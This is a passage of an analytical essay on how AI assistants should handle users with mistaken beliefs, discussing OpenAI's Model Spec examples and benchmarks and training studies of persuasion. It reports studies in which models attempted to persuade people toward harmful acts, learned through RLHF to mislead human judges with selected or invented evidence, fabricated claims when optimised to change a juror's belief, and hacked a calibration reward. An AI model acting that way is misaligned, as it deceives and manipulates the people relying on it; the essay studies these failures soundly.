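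The assistant is much less direct with a user who says that TV newscasters can read their thoughts. If the user shows no distress, the assistant in OpenAI's approved reply acknowledges that they seem to have noticed a strong link, mentions that our minds sometimes find meaningful patterns in coincidences, and then asks whether the newscasters ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. If the user is distressed and asks why the newscasters are targeting them, the assistant should decline to give reasons and suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

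Asking about times the newscasters got it wrong is a good way to help someone test a belief for themselves. But the first reply never says that newscasters can't read minds, and a person losing touch with reality might hear "you've noticed a strong link" as agreement. OpenAI tells the assistant to acknowledge the user's feelings without affirming the belief. Calmly saying that they can't read minds would do that more reliably, and could still lead into the same question.

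### The blood-pressure user

The rules conflict most when a user plans to stop taking their medication on Monday and asks for a menu. The rule against lying by omission requires the assistant to mention the risk of stopping, since knowing about it would materially change how the user sees the plan. OpenAI also wants the assistant to be "forthright", especially about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential.

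Under a separate rule, the assistant should provide information on medical, legal and financial questions without giving definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional, and should recommend a professional where appropriate. If a user plans to stop taking blood pressure tablets, a cautious assistant might conclude that it can list facts about high blood pressure but can't say "I think stopping the tablets is a mistake". The user could then take the facts as a routine warning and not notice that the assistant disagrees with the plan.

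The medical rule also has the higher level of authority, so on a strict reading it takes precedence. But "definitive advice" is better read as telling this patient what to take, which the assistant can't responsibly do without their records. The assistant can still give its honest opinion that the plan looks like a mistake, explain why, and suggest speaking to the doctor before Monday.

OpenAI also wants the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, a rule that users can't override. In its examples, the assistant is watching live video of someone cooking. It should say nothing when the cook walks away from a lit stove, because a warning would be premature, but it should speak up when black smoke rises from the pan. Stopping the tablets falls between these two cases. The possible harm is much worse than a burnt dinner, but it might not come for years, so the rule gives little guidance unless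 the user already has symptoms.

The closest example, from OpenAI, involves a different kind of decision. A user who is angry about missed promotions asks for a resignation letter because they are quitting tomorrow. The assistant remembers that they are saving for a home and want a stable income. In the approved reply, it says it wants to pause before drafting the letter, explains how quitting could delay the purchase, and suggests alternatives. A reply that simply provides the letter counts as a violation.

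An assistant that treated the blood-pressure user this way would hold back the menu until the user had considered the warning. That is more forceful than step 2, because the user has to deal with the objection before getting what they asked for. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's statement, in the same part of the rules, that the assistant's intention is never to persuade. The assistant could avoid the conflict by giving the warning first and the menu directly below it.

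Suppose the user had written, "Just the menu, no lectures." Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should probably still state the risk in one sentence and then drop the subject. Users can explicitly override the honesty default, but OpenAI tells the assistant to respect a decision once the user *understands* the concern, and this user may not know the risk.

OpenAI also sensibly asks the assistant to summarise the main points when the possible side effects of its own advice or actions are extensive, and to offer the details on request, so that the user stays in control "without being overwhelmed". An assistant that applied this rule to warnings would give the blood-pressure user steps 2 and 3 in the right order, and would not bury those steps under 40 claims about strokes.

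### The rent-cap user

In OpenAI's most useful example for the rent-cap letter, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. The assistant should write it, and OpenAI marks it as a violation to refuse on the ground that such limits could stop cities from accommodating growth. The assistant should therefore write the rent-cap user a good letter, whatever it thinks of the policy.

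The approved argument for low buildings is based on human scale and neighbourly streets, and the part OpenAI prints mentions no drawbacks. But the rule against lying covers misleading third parties as well as the user, and that includes newspaper readers, who expect a letter to the editor to be one-sided but factually accurate.

OpenAI's guidance on computer code suggests a way to reconcile these rules. If a user in a chat asks the assistant to add labels to a short program that contains a bug, the assistant should add the labels, leave the bug alone because the user didn't ask for a repair, and point it out at the end. It could handle the letter the same way, arguing for the cap as requested and then telling the user that the claim "a cap will lower rents" is too strong.

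The comparison is imperfect because a bug mostly hurts the programmer, who has read the note. The newspaper's readers will never see the assistant's note, so they depend on the user to act on it. The user is more likely to correct the letter if the assistant includes a more accurate version of the sentence to paste in.

The restriction on political persuasion doesn't prevent any of this, since the letter is for a general audience. It would apply if the user asked for a version aimed at people aged 18 to 25 that played on their money worries. OpenAI gives a similar request as an example of one to decline.

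The user's belief also mixes a factual question with a question of values. OpenAI wants the assistant to follow the evidence on the first and not take sides on the second, so the assistant has to separate them before it can apply either rule. It would end up arguing against the policy if it treated the whole subject as factual, and it would create false balance about the research if it treated everything as a matter of values.

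### When a developer chooses the viewpoint

OpenAI calls companies that build apps with its models "developers". Developers can give the model instructions that users don't see, and these instructions can override its defaults of objectivity and honesty.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. When a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is a flat no, followed by an argument that affirmative action contradicts itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. It generally gives developers broad latitude to give such instructions, although some forms of intentional deception violate its usage policies.

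This is a much larger exception to the rule against persuasion than "Change my mind". The tax user knows they asked for one side of the argument, but the affirmative-action user asked a sincere question and may mistake a position the developer chose for the assistant's own informed judgement.

The example is also hard to reconcile with another of OpenAI's rules. When hidden instructions materially change an answer, the assistant must not apply them in a way that misleads the user, unless the developer has marked them as confidential. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who allows only metric units and a user who asks for the distance to the Sun in miles. The assistant should say that it can't answer in miles, then give the figure in kilometres. It is strange to tell the user about a hidden rule on units but not about one on what the assistant will say it believes.

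In its March 2026 account of the rules, OpenAI explains that only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity, so that any change of stance stays transparent. This works when the user gives the instruction, but when a developer gives it, only the developer knows that the stance has changed.

OpenAI makes a stronger promise for its own products, committing never to use its own hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. The blood-pressure user is therefore better protected there than in an app from a supplement shop that has told the model to be enthusiastic about natural remedies. The law, OpenAI's usage policies and the rule about imminent harm would still apply in the shop's app, but a stroke that may be years away could easily fall outside that rule. OpenAI only encourages outside developers to give people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical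 information.

OpenAI relies partly on competition, expecting developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to do worse in an open market. Competition works best against faults that users can notice. An assistant that refuses half of all questions will soon annoy people, but they may not notice that an assistant is slanted, as the stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests.

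Disclosure would solve much of this problem without banning one-sided assistants. A campaign group could still offer a chatbot that argues for its cause, as long as the chatbot disclosed this at the start and whenever someone sincerely asked for its opinion. An honest campaign would lose little by disclosing this, since its supporters already know where it stands.

### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI has revised the rules several times since October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 and, in August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The second change applies directly to mistaken users, since someone who asks for a diet to go with a supplement is assuming that the supplement works.

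A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is built around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI added a default on supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the revision also drops most of the old style rules and calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

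Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. One new passage addresses how far an assistant should go for a user's own good. It warns against models that follow instructions too literally or seek immediate approval, but also against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, which undermines that person's agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

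OpenAI asks the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, the model can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

This is a better guide to the blood-pressure user's case than the resignation example is. The assistant can reasonably predict that most people who learned about the risk of a stroke would want to keep taking their tablets, which is a good reason to tell this user about the risk. If the user understands the warning and still prefers the supplement, the prediction was wrong about them, and the assistant can't use it as a reason to keep arguing.

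Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The flat-Earth example has always had this weakness, because stopping does almost no harm. A harder example would be a user who heard the warning about the tablets last week, went ahead anyway, and now asks for a second menu and mentions a headache.

The revision also adds several pages on how the model should use context, including its memories of earlier conversations. According to Mowshowitz, the model should use this information silently or work it in naturally where possible. That is helpful when the model leaves fish off a menu for a user who dislikes it, but more troubling if it silently uses its memory of the stroke a user's father had to choose the argument most likely to persuade that user.

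## How restraint could be measured

A developer can't tell whether its assistant shows restraint just by measuring how far users' beliefs move. If the blood-pressure user ends a conversation less sure of the supplement, they may have learned something, or the assistant may have worn them down. If their belief hasn't moved, the assistant may have stated its disagreement and respected their decision, or it may have said nothing useful. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, warn that rewarding models for leaving people's views alone might lead the models to stop users from changing their minds even when the users want to.

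A measure of restraint therefore needs either a standard for how much change is appropriate or a way to judge the assistant's replies directly, and researchers have tried both.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, and then retake the survey.

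*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes that an AI's influence on people's views should resemble the change that a deliberative poll produces. People who disagree about taxes might still agree that such a poll is a fair way to change someone's mind, so the standard doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which view is correct.

The researchers took results from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants. The polls covered 65 proposals on subjects such as tax, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. They then recruited 4,088 other Americans and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and a control group discussed travel. Everyone rated the proposals from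 0 to 10 before and after the discussion.

The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that gained support in the original polls also tended to gain support after the chats. This was true of both the political questions and the questions about chatbots, but the control group showed no such pattern. The six models influenced people in similar ways, though participants rated some as noticeably more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others.

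The polls on US policy had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by about 0.3 points, but the chats didn't detectably narrow it. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the chats, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than a fellow citizen with opposing views would, but they didn't test this explanation.

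They also raise several objections to their own standard. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and no choice is free of bias. The idea comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data come from the United States. Polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration and other issues where the relevant facts had changed. An AI might do better than a poll by supplying an important fact that the participants never heard, and it would then be wrong to penalise it for the difference. As Kroner Dale and colleagues point out, a model could also move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments.

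A more basic problem for measuring restraint is that the main result compares the direction of influence but not its strength. Suppose a deliberative poll raises support for three proposals by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 points. One assistant produces the same changes, while another presses hard and produces changes of 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4 points. If the measure is a correlation, both match the poll perfectly, even though the second moved people three times as far. Researchers could also compare the sizes of the changes, but it isn't obvious that ten minutes with a chatbot should change people's views as much as a full deliberative poll does.

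The standard suits some mistaken users better than others. A poll on rent caps could show how people who have heard both sides weigh the interests of current tenants against those of newcomers, but a citizens' panel isn't needed to find out whether the Earth is flat.

### Correcting facts without steering values

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) judged the assistant's replies directly in *HumanAgencyBench*. They tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency, a person's capacity to shape their own future. Two of the six are close to the two halves of restraint.

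The first test is correcting misinformation. A simulated user sends a paragraph of information that includes one false claim, and doesn't ask for anything in particular. The reply must point out the error to pass. This tests step 2, stating the disagreement unasked.

The second is avoiding value manipulation. The user states a strongly held but unusual value and must choose between it and something most people would prefer. For instance, someone might care so much about palindromes that they would rather earn $45,054 than $60,000. A good reply helps the user act on that value instead of steering them towards the money. The researchers chose harmless values because political and religious ones raise questions about other people's welfare, and a model might refuse to discuss them for unrelated reasons.

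GPT-4.1 wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour. Another model, o3, started each reply at ten points and deducted points for specific faults. The 25 models averaged 40% for correcting misinformation and 42% for avoiding value manipulation. For every developer except xAI, the typical reply to misinformation neither mentioned nor repeated the false claim (step 1).

Few models did well on both:

| Model | Correcting misinformation (%) | Avoiding value manipulation (%) |
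|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 85 | 56 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 79 | 35 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 71 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 67 | 54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36 | 66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15 | 32 |

Only GPT-5 (Thinking) and Grok 4 scored above 50% on both correcting errors and respecting odd preferences. Across all 25 models, the correlation between the two scores is about zero, so one is almost no use for predicting the other.

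The two scores are better reported separately because an average can hide different behavior. Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick both average about 51% over the two tests, but Claude often corrected the facts and then steered the user's values, while Llama mostly left both alone. An assistant could also easily do well on the values test by going along with everything, or on the misinformation test by arguing with everything. To do well on both, it has to tell a mistaken belief from an unusual preference. For example, a user with high blood pressure may be wrong about a supplement but is entitled to hate taking tablets.

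All these models are from 2025 or earlier. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested nine models from 2026 under different instructions. One instruction told the model to support the user's autonomy and not to manipulate their values or take over important decisions. Another told it to follow requests directly and avoid unnecessary caveats. On average, models scored 13 points higher on avoiding value manipulation with the first instruction than with the second, but only 3 points higher on correcting misinformation. For Claude Opus 4.8, the differences were 35 points and roughly zero.

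That is encouraging because it suggests a developer can make an assistant less inclined to override people's preferences without making it less willing to state facts. But the first instruction mentioned values, so the higher score partly shows that models follow instructions.

To check whether one language model can judge another on something as contested as human agency, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. o3's scores agreed moderately with the average human score, and more closely than individual people's scores agreed with everyone else's.

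Every test ends after a single reply, which is the main limitation for measuring restraint. An assistant that corrects the error and moves on therefore gets the same score as one that would have returned to it five times. Also, no test combines a false belief with an unusual value, and the blood-pressure user may well have both.

### Willingness to persuade

Testing persuasion on people is slow and expensive, and for some subjects it would be unethical. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) avoids these problems by measuring whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it would succeed. In its Attempt to Persuade Eval, the model under test talks to a simulated user who initially disbelieves a claim, and a separate model classifies each reply as a persuasion attempt or not.

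The test has 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, claims that would weaken human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as serious violence and exploitation. All the models argued for every harmless claim, but they differed on the claims for plainly harmful acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in about 30% of those cases. GPT-4o did so for 59 of the 100 claims, although it refused every request to help directly with the same acts. Its developer had apparently trained it to refuse to help with a crime but not to refuse to talk someone else into one.

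These results can change quickly from one version to the next, so a good score for one model is weak evidence about its successor. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) report in their summary of the work, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, that after they told Google about the problem, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme claims. But according to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request, while newer GPT and Claude models almost never did.

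Measuring attempts to persuade is useful for studying restraint because an assistant chooses what it writes but only partly controls whether the user is convinced. However, this evaluation always instructs the model to persuade, so it measures whether the model will refuse a bad instruction. The assistant talking to the blood-pressure user has no such instruction. Chang and colleagues ran a similar test without the instruction, as described earlier. A small forum study, *Cui bono ChatGPT 4o shows non deceptive strategic persuasion*, adapted the evaluation to check whether ChatGPT-4o steers people towards choices that favour AI over safety.

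The definition of an attempt is also too broad for this purpose. Kowal and colleagues count any content that apparently aims to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs. Telling the flat-Earth user once that the Earth is round and nagging them about it for an hour would both count. A measure of restraint would have to distinguish the two, but the researchers acknowledge that language models have trouble recognising different degrees of persuasive intent. It would be easier for the judge to count how often the assistant returns to a closed subject.

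### Whether models follow their developers' rules

Another approach is to check whether a developer's models follow its published rules. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers, using rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 20 test prompts for each rule with the help of GPT-4.1, 2,360 in total.

Their main measure is how often a developer's model follows the developer's own rules, as judged by another copy of the same model. This is a deliberately low bar, since a developer can hardly complain that its own model is biased against it. Anthropic's model passed 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Averaging over judges from all three companies gave similar figures, so leniency towards one's own model doesn't seem to have affected the results much.

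These percentages don't show which company's models behave best, because each company has different rules and some are easier to follow. Google's were written for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and Anthropic's came from its 2023 constitution. The researchers also chose prompts that would produce a mix of good and bad replies. The results for individual rules are more informative. GPT-4.1 scored below its own average on avoiding political manipulation and on handling advice in regulated fields such as medicine, both of which matter here.

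The study also found that a judge can apply a rule too literally. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm required the assistant to try to prevent it, but also to stick to disclaimers and generic advice. Judges therefore marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save someone's life. A judge applying a rule against persistence might similarly penalize an assistant for telling a user with stroke symptoms a second time to call an ambulance.

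OpenAI has published a test of its own. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific points in the company's rules. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. The overall results were:

| Model | Compliant replies (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 |
| o3 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89 |
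| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87 |

Most of the Model Spec's rules on persuasion are in its section on seeking the truth. In a sample run shown in the instructions for OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, complied with that section in 67% of cases, compared with 62% across all sections. The 67% figure is rough because it comes from a single reply per prompt.

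Some of the shortfall is deliberate. OpenAI says it usually writes its rules to describe how models should behave up to three months in the future. It also scored the older models against rules that didn't exist when it trained them. The October 2026 revision changed the rules again, so these scores may not apply to the current version.

Guo and Wolfe call their test a low-resolution view. It uses 596 conversations to cover 225 points, an average of fewer than three per point. A model could break the rule against being argumentative in half of all real disputes and barely change its overall score. The conversations are also short and fairly simple, and testing how a model treats a user who has closed a subject three times would require a longer one.

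A perfect score would show only that a model follows the rules, not that the rules are good. For example, a model that stopped disagreeing as soon as the flat-Earth user insisted would have behaved ideally under OpenAI's 2024 rules.

### Comparing a chat with a briefing

None of these tests measures how much of a change in belief comes from the evidence and how much from the way an assistant presents it. A fairly simple experiment could estimate this. Researchers would pick a false claim, recruit people who believe it, and randomly assign them to discuss it with an AI or to read a balanced briefing. The AI could use only the evidence in the briefing.

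Suppose, using invented numbers, that both groups start with an average belief of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief falls to 50 after the chat and to 60 after the briefing. The chat lowered belief by 30 points and the briefing by 20, so the briefing does not explain 10 points of the chat's influence.

The comparison can also identify an assistant that holds back too much. If belief fell only to 78 after the chat, the assistant would have done 18 points worse than the briefing, presumably because it avoided the subject or muddled the evidence. An assistant that answers requests for evidence well without pressing should produce a result close to the briefing's. Measuring the change in belief alone can't separate these cases, because it doesn't show how much change the evidence warrants.

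A 10-point gap does not prove that the AI manipulated anyone. There are several innocent explanations:

- The AI answered personal doubts that the briefing didn't address, as in the experiments on unfolding conspiracy theories.
- People skimmed the briefing but paid attention to the conversation.
- The AI explained a term or a statistic that some readers of the briefing misunderstood.

But the gap could also come from flattery, repetition, leaving out awkward evidence, or people saying they agreed so that the conversation would end. Researchers could narrow this down with a third group that reads the briefing, sends in questions and receives plain written answers. If belief in that group fell to 51, answering questions would explain nearly all of the gap. If it fell only to 59, something else about the chat would be responsible.

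Researchers could also ask all participants to explain the main evidence and the best objection to it. If the chat group changed their views more than the briefing group because they understood more, they should also give better explanations. If they changed their views more without understanding more, I would be more suspicious of the chat.

The most revealing check would repeat the experiment with a true claim that the AI argues against. Suppose the briefing raises belief in the claim from 80 to 85, while the chat lowers it to 65. The AI would then have left belief 20 points lower than the evidence alone would have. If the AI's extra influence on the false claim came from explaining the evidence well, most of that influence should disappear when the evidence supports the other side. But in experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories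 as at debunking them, which suggests that the influence might not disappear.

Researchers could simply instruct the AI to argue against the truth, and correct participants' beliefs afterwards. Using claims that the model itself gets wrong with high confidence would be more realistic, because a model may argue differently when it is told to defend a falsehood than when it is mistaken.

The experiment would need a fair number of people. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 25 points, groups of 50 would give a margin of error of about 10 points either way, as large as the gap in the illustration. Groups of 200 would halve that margin. The same average could also come from very different outcomes. An extra 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little further, or that one person in five moved 50 points further and the rest were unaffected. The second result would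 be more worrying if the people who moved were unusually lonely or anxious.

The weakest part of the design is the briefing, since somebody has to decide what counts as balanced. This is easy for the Earth's shape and manageable for blood-pressure drugs. For rent caps, the writer has to decide how to divide the space between tenants in capped homes and people still looking for a home. Having supporters and opponents approve the text would help, though they might agree only on something too bland to change anyone's mind.

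### What a full test would need

A full test of restraint would need at least to include both true and false claims, because an assistant that persuades people equally well of either is not simply passing on evidence. It would also need to cover both requested and unrequested persuasion, since a long argument that suits someone who asked to be proved wrong would annoy someone who wanted only a quick answer. Finally, it would need to follow people up months later to see whether any change in their beliefs had lasted.

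The existing tests each lack some of these:

| Test | True and false targets | Unasked and requested persuasion | Beliefs of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeliberationBench | No, policy proposals only | No, people were told to discuss the topic | Yes, immediately afterwards |
| HumanAgencyBench | False claims only, plus unusual values | Unasked only | No |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | Both | Only on instruction | No |
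| SpecEval | Only where a rule involves them | Only where a rule involves them | No |
| Model Spec Evals | Only where a rule involves them | Both, but in few conversations | No |

None of the five methods tracks beliefs over months, and four of them can't, because they don't test real people's beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues did follow up with participants and found that most of the AI's effect had worn off. A follow-up would be even more useful in the briefing experiment. If the chat group drifted back to 70 while the briefing group stayed at 62, the chat would have looked better at first but been worse for the patient over time. In the trial on HPV vaccines, the effect of official health material similarly outlasted that of the chatbots.

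How long a persuasive effect lasts doesn't prove whether someone was unduly influenced or learned something. People forget good reasons too, and they might remember a vivid appeal to a father's stroke longer than any trial result.

Developers release models far more often than anyone can run experiments of this length. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to test each new model on simulated users and recruit real people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. Kowal and colleagues are more sceptical of simulated belief changes, because language models don't reliably react as people do. Simulated users are safer for testing what the assistant writes. For example, a simulation can show that the assistant brought up strokes four times after the blood-pressure user had closed the subject, without having to predict whether that user would be convinced.

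A small test of that kind could run for a dozen messages. The simulated user would announce the plan, hear the warning, say that the decision is final, and go on asking about meals. Near the end, they would sincerely ask what the assistant thinks of the plan. The judge would check whether the assistant gave the warning, how often it returned to the subject uninvited, and whether it still disagreed when asked. In half of the conversations, the user would report a new symptom partway through, and the assistant would then be right to raise the subject again.

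Developers should keep the score for warning people separate from the score for not nagging them. Averaging the two would give 50% both to an assistant that never warns or nags and to one that always does both.

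## How restraint could be trained

Once a developer can score an assistant for warning people and for not nagging them, the developer can use those scores as rewards in training. Ordinary training alone is unlikely to teach an assistant to do both, because much of it depends on how people judge a reply when they read it.

### What ratings reward

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in human ratings. Longer answers look more helpful, and raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings aren't preferences, because people with no opinion will make one up when asked. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

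According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's rating data found that raters were also more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can amplify this preference. If agreeable answers win more comparisons than they deserve, the network that learns to predict ratings gives agreement higher scores, and training then makes the assistant more agreeable.

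The same process can therefore produce both overclaiming and flattery. Someone who asks "Does this supplement work?" hasn't stated a view, so a confident answer will probably rate well. Someone who says "I've decided, and I'd like some support" will probably rate praise higher. "I think this is a mistake, but it's your decision" could easily get a lower rating in both cases. And raters who judge one reply at a time can't see that the assistant has already mentioned strokes three times.

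In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes models more convincing without making them more correct. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely improved. In one set-up, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. People with more time might have caught more errors, but chatbot users are often in a hurry too.

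### Why persuasion is easy to train

In the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes argued that it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to explain things correctly. A developer can reward persuasion by asking people whether they were persuaded, but rewarding correct explanations requires experts to check them. Barnes estimated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with paid participants. But the essay noted that people's answers straight after a conversation may not reflect what they will believe or do later.

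In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK and tried two ways of training models to persuade. In one, they fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, they used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much a reply would change a person's view. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's view most.

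The second method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9 on a 100-point scale. That put it level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. The method added less than a point, on average, to models that leading companies had already trained extensively. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
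|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate information | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds. As a model makes more claims, it probably has to use ones it is less sure of.

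Rewarding a model directly for changing beliefs can teach it to fabricate. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. Another AI played the juror, and the main reward was how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction. With a stubborn juror, one model's average effect rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. It also pressed harder, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". After training, the model also invented more when it played a nutritionist advising a patient, a role it had never trained for. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards a model even more directly, after each message, for the change in a simulated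 listener's belief.

Training a model on truthful persuasion can also make it argue more often for conspiracy theories. Chang and colleagues saw this happen even though they had removed 280 deliberately deceptive arguments from the training essays.

The other half of Barnes's argument, that correct explanation is hard to reward, has become less true. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI with web search rate their models' claims, and on a sample its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Developers can now check individual claims easily, but checking whether a set of true claims gives a fair picture is much harder.

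### Training on written principles

A developer could write restraint into its published rules and train the model to follow them. In *deliberative alignment*, OpenAI teaches a model the text of its rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI says such techniques help but are "not a complete solution", partly because a model can behave well in training for unintended reasons. For example, a model might learn to drop a subject only when the user sounds annoyed, and so keep pressing a user who is polite.

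Written rules are also weak when training rewards breaking them. Wei and colleagues gave some of their prosecutors definitions of every acceptable and unacceptable strategy. The definitions initially cut the number of unacceptable strategies by 6% for one model and 14% for the other, but the benefit faded once training rewarded changes in belief. Sometimes a model's reasoning included a statement that a strategy was forbidden, and its reply used the strategy anyway.

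Principles might have a stronger effect if they came earlier in training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents from which their models first learned language. Another AI wrote the reflections using a constitution that covers values including non-manipulation, epistemic autonomy and calibration. Later training on conversations connected the assistant to the character expressed in the reflections.

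Models that saw the reflections from the start followed the constitution better than models that saw them only near the end of pretraining. They also chose the riskier option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training. That advantage grew from about 4 percentage points to 19 in a larger model with more training data. In another test, the researchers removed from the later training every example that cited a particular article. On average, the models still cited that article 21% as often as usual, while a model without the reflections never did.

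That is promising for restraint, since no developer can write an example for every mistaken belief. But in the tests, models mostly chose between written options, and the training conversations had only one turn each, so a model couldn't practise dropping a subject. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Minder and colleagues don't know whether the effect would survive reinforcement learning. Further training on chemistry material weakened the effect, although mixing in 5% of the earlier safety examples restored most of what was lost.

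### Rewarding accuracy, calibration and brevity

Experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues showed that instructing an assistant to use only accurate claims does little to restrain it when it is right. A model that can recognise falsehoods also does not necessarily avoid them. Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutor models to identify invented evidence almost perfectly, but the models used about as many unacceptable strategies as before.

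Rewards for calibration can teach a model to state how sure it is. Suppose an answer gets one point minus ConfidenceBench's penalty, the squared gap between stated probability and outcome. A model that is right 70% of the time would average 0.79 points if it said "70%" and 0.70 if it said "100%", so the reward favors stating accurate confidence. But the model could get a full point by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) documents a small model exploiting a reward of this kind and calls the behavior "selective confidence reward hacking". In the example above, an extra point for each correct answer removes the incentive, because trying to answer correctly and saying "70%" then averages 1.49 points, while the deliberately wrong answer still gets 1.

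Another approach is to penalize wrong answers and let the model abstain, as in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025). If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and an abstention scores zero, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% sure. For the blood-pressure user, abstaining helps only if the assistant says it doesn't know. If it leaves the supplement out of the reply without saying so, it returns to step 1.

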